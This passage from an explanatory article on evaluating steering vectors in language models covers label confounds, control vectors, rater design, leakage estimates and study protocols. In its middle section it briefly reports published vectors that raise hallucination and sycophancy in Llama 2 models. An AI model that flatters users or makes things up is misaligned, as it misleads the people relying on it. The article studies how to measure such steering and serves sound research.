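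The vector might have favored the bottom line of the list rather than the letter C, so Gao and colleagues also varied the order of the lines and replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3. Six labellings, three sets of symbols and six orders gave each question 108 versions. Position in the list mattered less than position in the alphabet. A vector built with C as the target also favored Z and 3, though more weakly. Three of the four models followed the symbol more than the meaning, but the Qwen model followed the meaning more (2.20, compared with 1.55 for the symbol).

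The letter effect arose where the model processed the answer options. When Gao and colleagues computed the vector at the end of the situation, before the options appeared, the letter effect fell from 0.218 to 0.004 on a probability scale. But the effect on meaning was also tiny, at 0.017 before the change and 0.007 after it, so the new vector hardly steered the model at all.

Other tasks gave mixed results, which suggest that the letter problem is common enough to test for but far from universal. When the models judged whether one sentence followed from another, the average effect again followed the letter, with Qwen again the exception. When they judged actions as bad, acceptable or good, the average effect followed the meaning under all five relabellings. That task also used different layers, a different strength and pairs that were not matched for context, so it is unclear which difference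 mattered.

One obvious fix is to balance the letters, which Gao and colleagues did by averaging the vectors from all six labellings. This weakened the preference for the old symbol in every model. Llama and Gemma switched to following the meaning, but Mistral still slightly preferred the symbol.

Even when the training examples are balanced, a steering vector can work better in some cases than in others. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) used 40 sets of questions and randomised whether the desired answer was A or B, and Yes or No where that applied. The letters should have cancelled out of the vectors, but steering still worked better when the desired answer had a particular letter or word, and which one varied between sets. In several sets, steering pushed almost half the questions in the wrong direction. Similarly,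 a kindness vector made from balanced stories could work well in family stories and poorly elsewhere. Only a test in both settings would show this.

Multiple-choice results may not carry over to free text. Gao and colleagues tested published vectors for hallucination (making things up), refusal and sycophancy in two Llama 2 models, using both multiple-choice questions and free text. The hallucination vector worked in both kinds of test. The refusal vector strongly shifted the models toward the refusing answer in multiple-choice questions but did not make them refuse more often in free text. The sycophancy vector did not increase sycophancy on the multiple-choice questions but raised it in free text by 1.11 points on a scale of 0 to 10.

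Three LLM judges scored the 918 free-text responses. As a check, two volunteers scored each of 180 responses without seeing which model had written it, how strongly it had been steered or how the judges had scored it. One of the researchers settled the 17 cases in which the volunteers differed by three points or more, under the same conditions. The final human scores correlated with the judges' at 0.927, which is good evidence that steering changed the hallucination and sycophancy that people perceive. But the volunteers scored only the behavior that each vector was meant to change, so the check would have missed anything else that changed with it.

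In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) also kept the vector and strength the same while changing the test. They steered models that were either answering questionnaires about risk or performing risk-taking tasks, and found that largely separate directions controlled what the models said about themselves and what they did. A vector that makes a model describe itself as kind may therefore have little effect on how kind the characters in its stories are.

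For stories, the equivalent of relabelling is to test kindness in settings without the things that usually accompany it, such as families. A researcher could keep the vector the same and test it on stories about customer complaints, a tax audit and a crew of strangers on a ship. If kindness rises in all of them, the vector does not depend on families. But this method can only detect confounds that vary between the tests. If every steered text also became longer and more cheerful, changing the setting would not show whether raters were responding to those changes.

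### Comparing with other vectors

Researchers usually control for the general disturbance that steering causes by also testing a random vector of the same length as the steering vector. Random vectors barely changed the scores in the tests by Ong and colleagues and by Kuli.

Luo and colleagues argue that this control is too easy to beat. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to any given vector, so the test compares the steering vector only with directions unlike it. Vectors of equal length can also disturb a model to very different degrees. They therefore adjusted the vectors until they all changed the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts by about the same amount.

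One study compared its anti-sycophancy vector, which had an effect of 4.23 on the model's answer scores, with three sets of 320 vectors. The first set was random. The second was drawn from the eight main directions along which the model's activations vary. The third was built from the original contrast pairs, but with the order of subtraction chosen at random for each pair.

| Comparison vectors | 95% had an effect below | Stronger than the real vector | Similarity to the real vector of 0.5 or more |
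|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Main directions of variation | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 7.8% |
| Pairs with random signs | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25.3% |

The random vectors had 26.5% of the real vector's effect on average. Ong and colleagues' random vectors had a much smaller effect, perhaps because they did not match the disturbance in this way, though the models and scores also differed. Where random vectors have an effect, researchers should subtract it before attributing the rest to the target.

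Random signs seem to offer an ideal control, because the new vectors come from the same texts and differ only in having lost the link with the target. Many of them nevertheless resembled the original. If $d_i$ is the difference within pair $i$ and $u$ is the direction of the real vector, the typical similarity between a random-sign vector and the real one is roughly

$$A = \frac{\sqrt{\text{mean of } (d_i \cdot u)^2}}{\sqrt{\text{mean of } \lVert d_i \rVert^2}}$$

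$A$ is the typical length of a difference along the real vector divided by the difference's typical total length. When the pairs all differ along nearly the same line, random signs leave a short vector on that line, and scaling it up largely restores the original or its opposite. In this model, $A$ was 0.61 and the measured value was 0.58. The formula does not depend on the number of pairs, so collecting more does not help. All four random-sign vectors that beat the real one were close copies of it, with similarities of at least 0.80, so their success is weak evidence against it.

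The comparison vectors' effects were not proportional to their similarity to the real vector. Across all the comparison vectors, those with a similarity of around 0.30 had 73% of the real vector's effect on average. These figures come from one behavior and one layer of one model. If they hold more widely, a family vector that only loosely resembles the kindness vector could still make characters much kinder, which is another reason to check how the family control affects kindness.

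None of these three sets can separate the effect of kindness from the effect of families. A vector that is two parts kindness and one part family would easily beat random directions, partly because raters like families. A win rules out general disturbance of the model as the explanation, but the researcher still needs the family vector or the fixed themes to find out which attribute caused the win.

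### Many vectors, one effect

Even a perfect test of behavior could not prove that a vector is the model's own direction for kindness. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a short proof. For small steering strengths, the change in the model's output is approximately $\alpha J v$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the later layers respond to changes in the activations. If the later layers ignore some direction $v_0$, then $J v_0 = 0$ and

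$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv$$

Adding any multiple of $v_0$ to $v$ does not change its effect, so ratings of the output cannot be used to determine which of the resulting vectors represents kindness inside the model. The proof relies on the linear approximation and requires the later layers to ignore the direction $v_0$ on every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the ignored directions from how activations vary rather than measuring them in $J$ itself.

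They tested the idea on five traits, including politeness and agreeableness, in two models. Adding a random vector at right angles to the steering vector changed the trait scores by only about 0.12 standard deviations on average. They conclude that the outputs were equivalent, but one of their measurements suggests that the outputs changed considerably. When the added vector was as long as the steering vector, it shifted the model's scores for the next token by 54% to 105% as much as steering did.

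A steering vector can be written as a pair of numbers, its amounts of kindness and family. Raters who score only kindness, even perfectly, can't distinguish $(1, 0)$ from $(1, 0.5)$, although the second puts families in the stories. They could if they also scored family. Vectors that differ only in a direction that doesn't affect the model's output would still tie on every scale, but this is less worrying for evaluation, because the tie is harmless for anyone who just wants kind characters. Venkatesh and Kurapath call this limitation "representational, not functional".

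In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla examined the vectors themselves. The study broke down the vectors for 950 concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many candidate features, and checked whether the feature for the right concept stood out. It was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases. This may be partly due to the autoencoder, but the result is a reason not to treat a vector's name as a description of its contents.

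Many of these controls rely on the assumption that doubling a vector doubles its effect and that adding two vectors adds their effects. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, built vectors for which neither assumption holds. One vector steers a model toward four different tasks at four different strengths, and one of the tasks is to write with negative sentiment. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer toward a different task but steer toward an unrelated third task when added together.

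Hewitt trained these vectors to behave this way, so they show what is possible rather than what usually happens. Vectors computed as a difference of means might behave more regularly, although Hewitt sees no reason to consider them more natural. The side effects of ordinary vectors in *PERSONA* added up exactly, but the disgust vector in the emotion study mostly made texts less cheerful until the researchers increased its strength.

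A test at one strength describes the vector only at that strength. A kindness vector that doesn't change how often families appear in stories at 0.1 may make them much more common at 0.3, and finding no change at 0.3 is little evidence that there is none at 0.1. Researchers need to repeat the factorial test across the range of strengths people will use, and count families as well as kind acts at each one. If they plan to add a second vector, for instance to keep families out, they have to test the sum as a new vector.

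## How should raters be asked, and how should their ratings be analysed?

Raters can mistake one attribute for another even when the prompts hold the family theme fixed. The questions on the rating form and their order determine which of these mistakes a researcher can detect.

### Three ways to ask

A researcher can put a scale for every attribute on one form, ask each rater about only one attribute, or show people pairs of texts and ask what differs before naming any attribute. For 200 stories, four attributes and three ratings per attribute, the combined form takes 600 readings and the single-attribute forms take 2,400. Asking people to describe the differences takes far fewer readings, but someone has to sort the answers into categories.

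| Format | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| All attributes on one form | changes in every listed attribute | halo effects between the scales, and attributes not on the list |
| One attribute per rater | scores that move together only because one person gave them | the influence of the text itself on a score |
| Open description first | attributes nobody thought to list | the size of a change, and attributes few readers notice |

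The full form revealed the disgust in the emotion study's angry texts. It may also make raters less likely to count a story's heartwarming quality as kindness, because they can record it separately, but this is a guess. A drawback is that listing "family theme" on the form makes raters look for it. The evidence that separate tasks reduce halo effects is mixed and comes from other kinds of generated text.

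Open description matters most when a side effect is hard to predict. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, the researchers built a vector from English sentences and their French translations, then added it while a model generated images. The images gained mansard roofs and Art Nouveau posters, and the people in them looked more feminine. Few researchers would think to include a femininity scale when testing a language vector. The researchers knew which vector they had used when they looked at the images, so it would be a stricter check to ask for descriptions from raters who didn't know.

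If one reader in ten would mention an attribute, 30 readers have a 96% chance of producing at least one mention. If only one in fifty would, the chance is 45%. Open description therefore works well for obvious changes but often misses subtle ones. It has to be done before the scoring, and preferably by different people, because a rater who has just scored 40 stories for kindness will probably describe the next pair in terms of kindness.

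### Pairs, and true-or-false statements

The same cross-modal study is a good example of a blind comparison. Three reviewers independently judged each of 320 pairs of outputs, half of them text and half images, as a check on the study's LLM judge. Each pair contained a steered output and its unsteered counterpart in random order, and reviewers didn't know which was steered or how strongly. They chose the output that showed more of a named quality, such as happiness, or called it a tie. In about half the cases, the question named the opposite quality, such as sadness.

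Steered outputs often look odd, so if every question named the quality that steering was meant to increase, a reviewer could do well by always choosing the odder text. If each question instead asks about either quality at random, that strategy gives the right answer only about half the time. Randomising doesn't stop reviewers from relying on a confounded attribute such as families, however. A reviewer who takes families as a sign of happiness will be marked correct both for choosing the family story as happier and for choosing the other story as sadder.

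The researchers took the majority answer for each pair and compared it with the judge's, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of pairs on which the two agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa was 0.62. If chance agreement were 40%, the two would have agreed on 77% of pairs. The judge's instructions included examples of the reviewers' answers, ten for texts and ten for images, so part of the agreement may come from the judge imitating the reviewers' standards.

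Baumler and Daumé (2026), in *When Stereotypes GTG*, asked raters to judge single statements instead of comparisons. First, 414 people wrote short stories on their phones, most of them with word suggestions that followed or went against gender stereotypes. A language model labelled the characters' gender and traits, and ten graduate students checked 560 of the labels. For each label, a student read a story and marked one statement as true or false, for example that a teacher has a likable personality.

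Kappa between the students and the model was 0.768 overall. It was 0.782 for gender and nearly as high, 0.757, for the other traits, even though those are more subjective. The sample appears to have had equal numbers of true and false labels. If so, the students agreed with the model on about 88% of them. Apparently only one student checked each label, so we can't tell from the study how often two students would have agreed.

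Having separate statements for "likable" and "repellent" was useful because raters could mark both false when a story revealed nothing about the teacher's personality. On a single scale from repellent to likable, that story would probably have ended up in the middle, together with stories about teachers who were a bit of each.

The instructions are less suitable for a study of kindness because students had to mark a trait as true if they could reasonably infer it. A rater could then infer kindness just because a character is a grandmother. A narrower statement, such as "a character makes a sacrifice to help someone", is true only if the text describes such an act.

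The study's survey suggests how strong such inferences could be. Participants were asked how their closest friends see various groups, and they gave straight women an average of 72.5 out of 100 for warmth and straight men 42.8. Steering that replaces a male colleague with a grandmother could raise a warmth score even if the character does the same things.

### What blinding cannot remove

Blind raters still see the family theme and can use it to guess the condition. If half the stories are steered, and 80% of steered stories and 30% of unsteered ones have families, a rater who guesses "steered" whenever a family appears will be right 75% of the time. Raters who read dozens of stories may notice the pattern. Asking them at the end which stories they thought were steered and why takes little time, and their reasons may reveal a co-occurring attribute.

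### Details that readers fill in

Political scientists face a similar problem in survey experiments, where they describe an imaginary situation, change one detail and compare people's answers. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, point out that readers use the changed detail to infer other things. Two versions of a description are information equivalent if they leave every reader with the same beliefs about the background. If $Z$ is 1 or 0 depending on the version, and $B_i$ is what reader $i$ believes about some background feature, then

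$$B_i(Z=1) = B_i(Z=0) \quad \text{for every } i$$

The researchers told 3,080 Americans about a country that was developing nuclear weapons, and varied whether it was a democracy. They then asked placebo questions about things the changed detail should not affect, such as the country's region, religion and wealth. To keep people from treating wealth as a result of democracy, they asked what the country had been like ten years earlier.

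In the simplest version of the experiment, the two groups gave different answers to every placebo question. People who read about a democracy thought the country was richer, more likely to be mostly Christian and more likely to be a US ally. Any of these beliefs could have affected whether they supported an attack on it.

Dafoe and colleagues tested three remedies:

| Remedy | What the researchers did | Effect on background beliefs |
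|---|---|---|
| Ask readers to think abstractly | told them the situation was general and not about a country in the news | little or none |
| State the details | described the country's trade, alliances and military strength | smaller differences on those details and closely related ones, but large differences on the others |
| Leave the changed detail to chance | described a gunman who either kills the president, leading to a military coup, or only wounds him, so that democracy survives | the smallest differences overall |

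The third remedy works because readers learn little about a country's religion from where a bullet landed. The first remedy failed, which is a reason to be cautious about telling raters to "ignore the family theme", although that is a different kind of instruction.

A placebo question could ask whether the main character has children, in workplace stories that don't mention any. If raters say yes more often for the steered stories, they are assuming a family that the prompts were supposed to exclude. The prompts could then state in both conditions that the character lives alone and has no relatives in the city. Another version could leave meeting a relative to chance, with a hospital rota sending a nurse either to her aunt's ward or to a stranger's. Raters then couldn't infer anything about the nurse's personality from the meeting.

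But stating details can backfire. Dafoe and colleagues explain that placing the imaginary country in the Middle East would make readers infer even more about its religion from whether it is a democracy. Too many fixed details also make a story implausible. Leaving a detail to chance can cause problems too. In another experiment, a lottery decided who received free childcare from an employer, yet the winners and losers still had different beliefs about the company, perhaps because the losers concluded that it offered very few places. Researchers should therefore ask the placebo questions again after applying a remedy.

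### Several attributes in the same words

Two texts can also differ in several ways before readers infer anything. In *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, Fong and Grimmer study attributes such as the negativity of a campaign advertisement. They call these attributes latent treatments because a researcher can change them only by changing the words, which may change other attributes too.

They illustrate the problem with invented figures for the share of people who vote after seeing an advertisement:

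| | Not about policy | About policy |
|---|---|---|
| Not negative | 40% | 50% |
| Negative | 35% | 39% |

Negativity lowers turnout by 5 percentage points in one column and by 11 in the other. If half of all the advertisements are about policy, the average effect is 8 points. But if only a quarter of the negative advertisements are about policy, compared with two thirds of the others, average turnout is 36% after negative advertisements and 46.7% after the rest. The difference is 10.7 points instead of 8. Randomly assigning advertisements to people does not correct this error.

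Fong and Grimmer recommend using many texts for each condition. In one experiment, they tested whether telling Americans about a US commitment to Hong Kong increased support for protesters there. They wrote 100 versions of the commitment and combined them with varied versions of other arguments, which gave 555,660 possible texts.

They then considered whether dates might have affected readers on their own, since many of the texts mentioned dates from the 1980s and 1990s. Because some texts had dates and others did not, the researchers could measure this effect and adjust for it. With only one text per condition, they would have needed a new experiment. The adjustment reduced the estimated effect of the commitment only from 5.23 to 4.74 points on a 100-point scale, and from 2.68 to 2.54 in a repeat of the experiment.

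A steered model produces many different texts, so an evaluator who keeps them all can later count how many have another attribute, such as mentioning a grandmother. Fong and Grimmer advise starting with attributes that are common and likely to affect the response. They also warn against adjusting for a consequence of the target attribute, such as hostile tone in a study of negative advertisements, because that tone is part of what makes an advertisement negative.

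It can be hard to tell whether an attribute is separate from the one being studied or part of it. In the same paper, Fong and Grimmer analysed how Americans rated Donald Trump's tweets on a scale from −200 to 200. Democrats rated tweets attacking the media or Hillary Clinton about 45 points lower than other tweets. Adjusting for whether a tweet expressed positive sentiment reduced the gap to 34 points. The right figure depends on whether negative sentiment counts as part of an attack, which researchers should decide before looking at the results.

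### Measuring leakage with edited stories

Leakage is the part of a rise in the target score that comes from raters responding to another attribute. To measure it, a researcher can edit only the family theme in finished stories. For instance, a grandmother becomes a neighbour, but everyone does and says the same things. Different people should rate the two versions for kindness, since anyone who saw both would notice the edit.

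Let $b_F$ be the average number of points that a family theme adds in these pairs, and $\Delta F$ the increase in the share of family stories under steering. The leakage is

$$L = b_F\,\Delta F$$

In the kindness example, the edit adds 1 point and steering raises the share of family stories from 30% to 80%, so the leakage is $1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$. The mean rating rose by 0.7, which leaves 0.2 for kindness and anything else that changed. The calculation depends on several assumptions:

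- The edit changes only the family theme. If the neighbour also sounds more formal than the grandmother did, the 1 point includes the effect of formality.
- The families in the edited stories resemble the ones that steering adds. A sister mentioned once may affect raters much less than a grandmother at the center of the plot.
- A family theme adds the same number of points to every story. Suppose instead that it adds 1.5 points when the characters are unkind and 0.5 when they are kind. Editing only kind stories would put the leakage at 0.25 when it is really about 0.5.
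- Raters use the scale in the same way for the edited stories and the main comparison, and few stories are near the top of the scale, where an added family could not raise the score.
- Whoever counts the family stories counts them correctly.

Editing stories from both conditions, adding families to some and removing them from others, makes the second and third assumptions safer. If several attributes changed, the researcher can estimate the leakage from each and sum the estimates, provided that the effects are additive and no edit changes two attributes at once. The researcher can't tell from the estimate whether the families came from the vector or from the kinder characters.

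A second design can check the result. In *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments*, Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018) propose giving some people information about a possible intermediate step and withholding it from others. This can identify the controlled direct effect, the effect of a treatment with that step held fixed. In a steering study, prompts that fix the theme serve the same purpose. In the factorial example, steering raised the rating by 0.2 with the theme fixed and by 0.7 with open prompts. The 0.5 difference matches the leakage from the edits. If it didn't match, one of the assumptions would probably be wrong, or steering might affect kindness differently when the prompt fixes the theme.

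### Why comparing only family stories can mislead

Steering changes which stories are about family, so comparing the steered family stories with the unsteered ones can be misleading, even though both groups share the theme.

Suppose 30 of 100 prompts are about life at home and usually produce kind characters, while the other 70 rarely do. Without steering, only the home prompts produce family stories. The steering vector adds families to 50 of the other 70 stories but doesn't change any character's kindness.

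| | Family stories | Kind characters among them | Other stories | Kind characters among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 30 | 24 (80%) | 70 | 14 (20%) |
| Steered | 80 | 34 (43%) | 20 | 4 (20%) |

In both conditions, 38 of the 100 stories have kind characters. Among family stories, however, the share falls from 80% to 43%, which makes it seem that steering made the characters much less kind. The share falls because the steered group includes 50 stories from prompts that seldom produce kindness.

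Statistical adjustment has the same problem. A regression of kindness on steering that controls for the family theme would estimate that steering lowered the share of kind stories by about 22 percentage points. Dafoe and colleagues give the same warning about survey experiments, where holding fixed a consequence of the treatment can introduce bias.

Comparing the two stories from each prompt avoids the problem, as does grouping stories by the type of prompt, because the researcher chose that before steering. With or without the vector, 24 of the 30 home stories and 14 of the other 70 have kind characters. If raters still add one point for a family, the mean kindness rating over all the stories rises by 0.5, and the edited pairs correctly show that all of this rise is leakage. The leakage estimate uses the number of family stories after steering, but it takes the effect of a family theme from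 the edits, not from comparing these two groups.

### Two attributes and two kinds of rater

An LLM judge can provide a second set of scores, but agreement between people and the judge doesn't show that their scores measure kindness. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a stricter test for psychological measures. Researchers measure at least two traits with at least two methods, then correlate every set of scores with every other. Scores for the same trait should agree across methods (convergent validity), and they should agree more closely with each other than with scores for a different trait (discriminant validity).

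The example below continues the earlier invented case, in which people and an LLM judge agreed at 0.55 but both mostly responded to family content when they scored kindness. The traits are kindness and family theme, and the methods are people and the judge.

| | Kindness, people | Family theme, people | Kindness, judge | Family theme, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kindness, people** | (0.55) | | | |
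| **Family theme, people** | 0.60 | (0.90) | | |
| **Kindness, judge** | 0.55 | 0.60 | (0.55) | |
| **Family theme, judge** | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | (0.90) |

The figures in parentheses are reliabilities, which measure how consistently a method scores the same trait. They should be among the highest values in the matrix, according to Lancaster University's introduction, *Multitrait-multimethod matrix*.

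The kindness scores fail the second test because the judge's kindness scores correlate more strongly with people's family scores (0.60) than with people's kindness scores (0.55). The usual check misses this because it uses only the correlations between people's and the judge's scores for the same attribute, and these seem acceptable for both kindness (0.55) and family theme (0.90). Kindness and family themes are unrelated in this example, so all four values of 0.60 would have been zero if both methods had been measuring only kindness.

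The position of a high correlation in the matrix helps to identify the error. If people's kindness scores correlate at 0.60 with their own family scores but at only 0.10 with the judge's family scores, the likely cause is a halo effect in the people's ratings. A high correlation between one method's kindness scores and the other's family scores could mean that both methods share a shortcut, or that kindness and family themes really occur together in the stories. To tell these explanations apart, the researcher can compute the matrix on stories in which half the kind characters and half the unkind ones have families.

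Steering can also distort the correlation matrix. Suppose it raises the share of kind stories from 20% to 80% and the share of family stories from 30% to 80%. If the researcher pools equal numbers of steered and unsteered stories, the two attributes correlate at 0.30 even if they are unrelated within each condition. Computing a separate matrix for each condition avoids this.

The test also works best when the methods make different mistakes. A third method, such as counting the acts of help in each story according to written rules, would provide a more independent comparison than an LLM judge does.

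### A minimal protocol

A small team can check one target attribute and one co-occurring attribute with 40 prompts and about a dozen people:

1. Write down what counts as the target. Generate one steered and one unsteered story for each prompt and keep all of them.
2. Show 20 of the pairs to three people in random order and ask what differs, without naming an attribute. Choose the attribute they mention most often that isn't part of the target.
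3. Have two people who will not rate the target record whether that attribute appears in each of the 80 stories.
4. Choose one story from each prompt, half of them steered, and make a copy in which only the co-occurring attribute is different. Add it to some stories and remove it from others.
5. Divide nine raters into three groups. Give each rater 40 stories, one from each prompt, so that nobody sees two versions of a story and each version gets three ratings. Ask only about the target.
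6. Compare the steered and unsteered stories prompt by prompt. Report the rise in the rating, the change in the co-occurring attribute and the estimated leakage. Don't drop any stories because of what steering put in them.

A study of this size can detect large leakage but not a small real effect. Suppose the results match the kindness example and the differences between paired versions have a standard deviation of 1 point. If we treat the count of family stories as exact and the errors as independent, the 95% interval for the leakage runs from about 0.35 to 0.65. The interval for the remaining 0.2 runs from −0.15 to 0.55, so the team could not tell whether kindness had changed. With 200 prompts and 200 edited stories, this second interval would be about 0.05 to 0.35.

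### A fuller protocol

A study that wants to claim specific control over kindness needs more conditions as well as more stories:

1. Before generating anything, write down the definition of the target, the planned comparisons and the smallest effect that would matter.
2. Use at least 200 open prompts, plus workplace and family prompts that fix the theme. Run them without steering, with the kindness vector and with a family vector, at every steering strength that people are likely to use.
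3. Ask 30 readers to describe the differences between paired stories. Add a scale for each attribute that several of them mention.
4. Give each attribute to a separate group of raters. For kindness, combine the rating with true-or-false statements about what the characters do, and include one or two placebo questions.
5. Have a small additional group score every attribute on one form. If its scores correlate much more strongly than those from the separate groups, the form is probably producing a halo effect.
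6. Edit each suspected attribute in stories from both conditions, adding it to some and removing it from others. Use several wordings, so that the result doesn't depend on one kind of grandmother.
7. Have an LLM judge score each attribute in a separate call, and count acts of help by written rules as a third method. Compute the multitrait-multimethod matrix separately for steered and unsteered stories.
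8. Estimate the leakage from each attribute and compare the total with the difference between the open and fixed-theme results. Report both figures if they disagree.
9. Publish the stories, edits and individual ratings, so that someone who later suspects another attribute can measure it without repeating the study.
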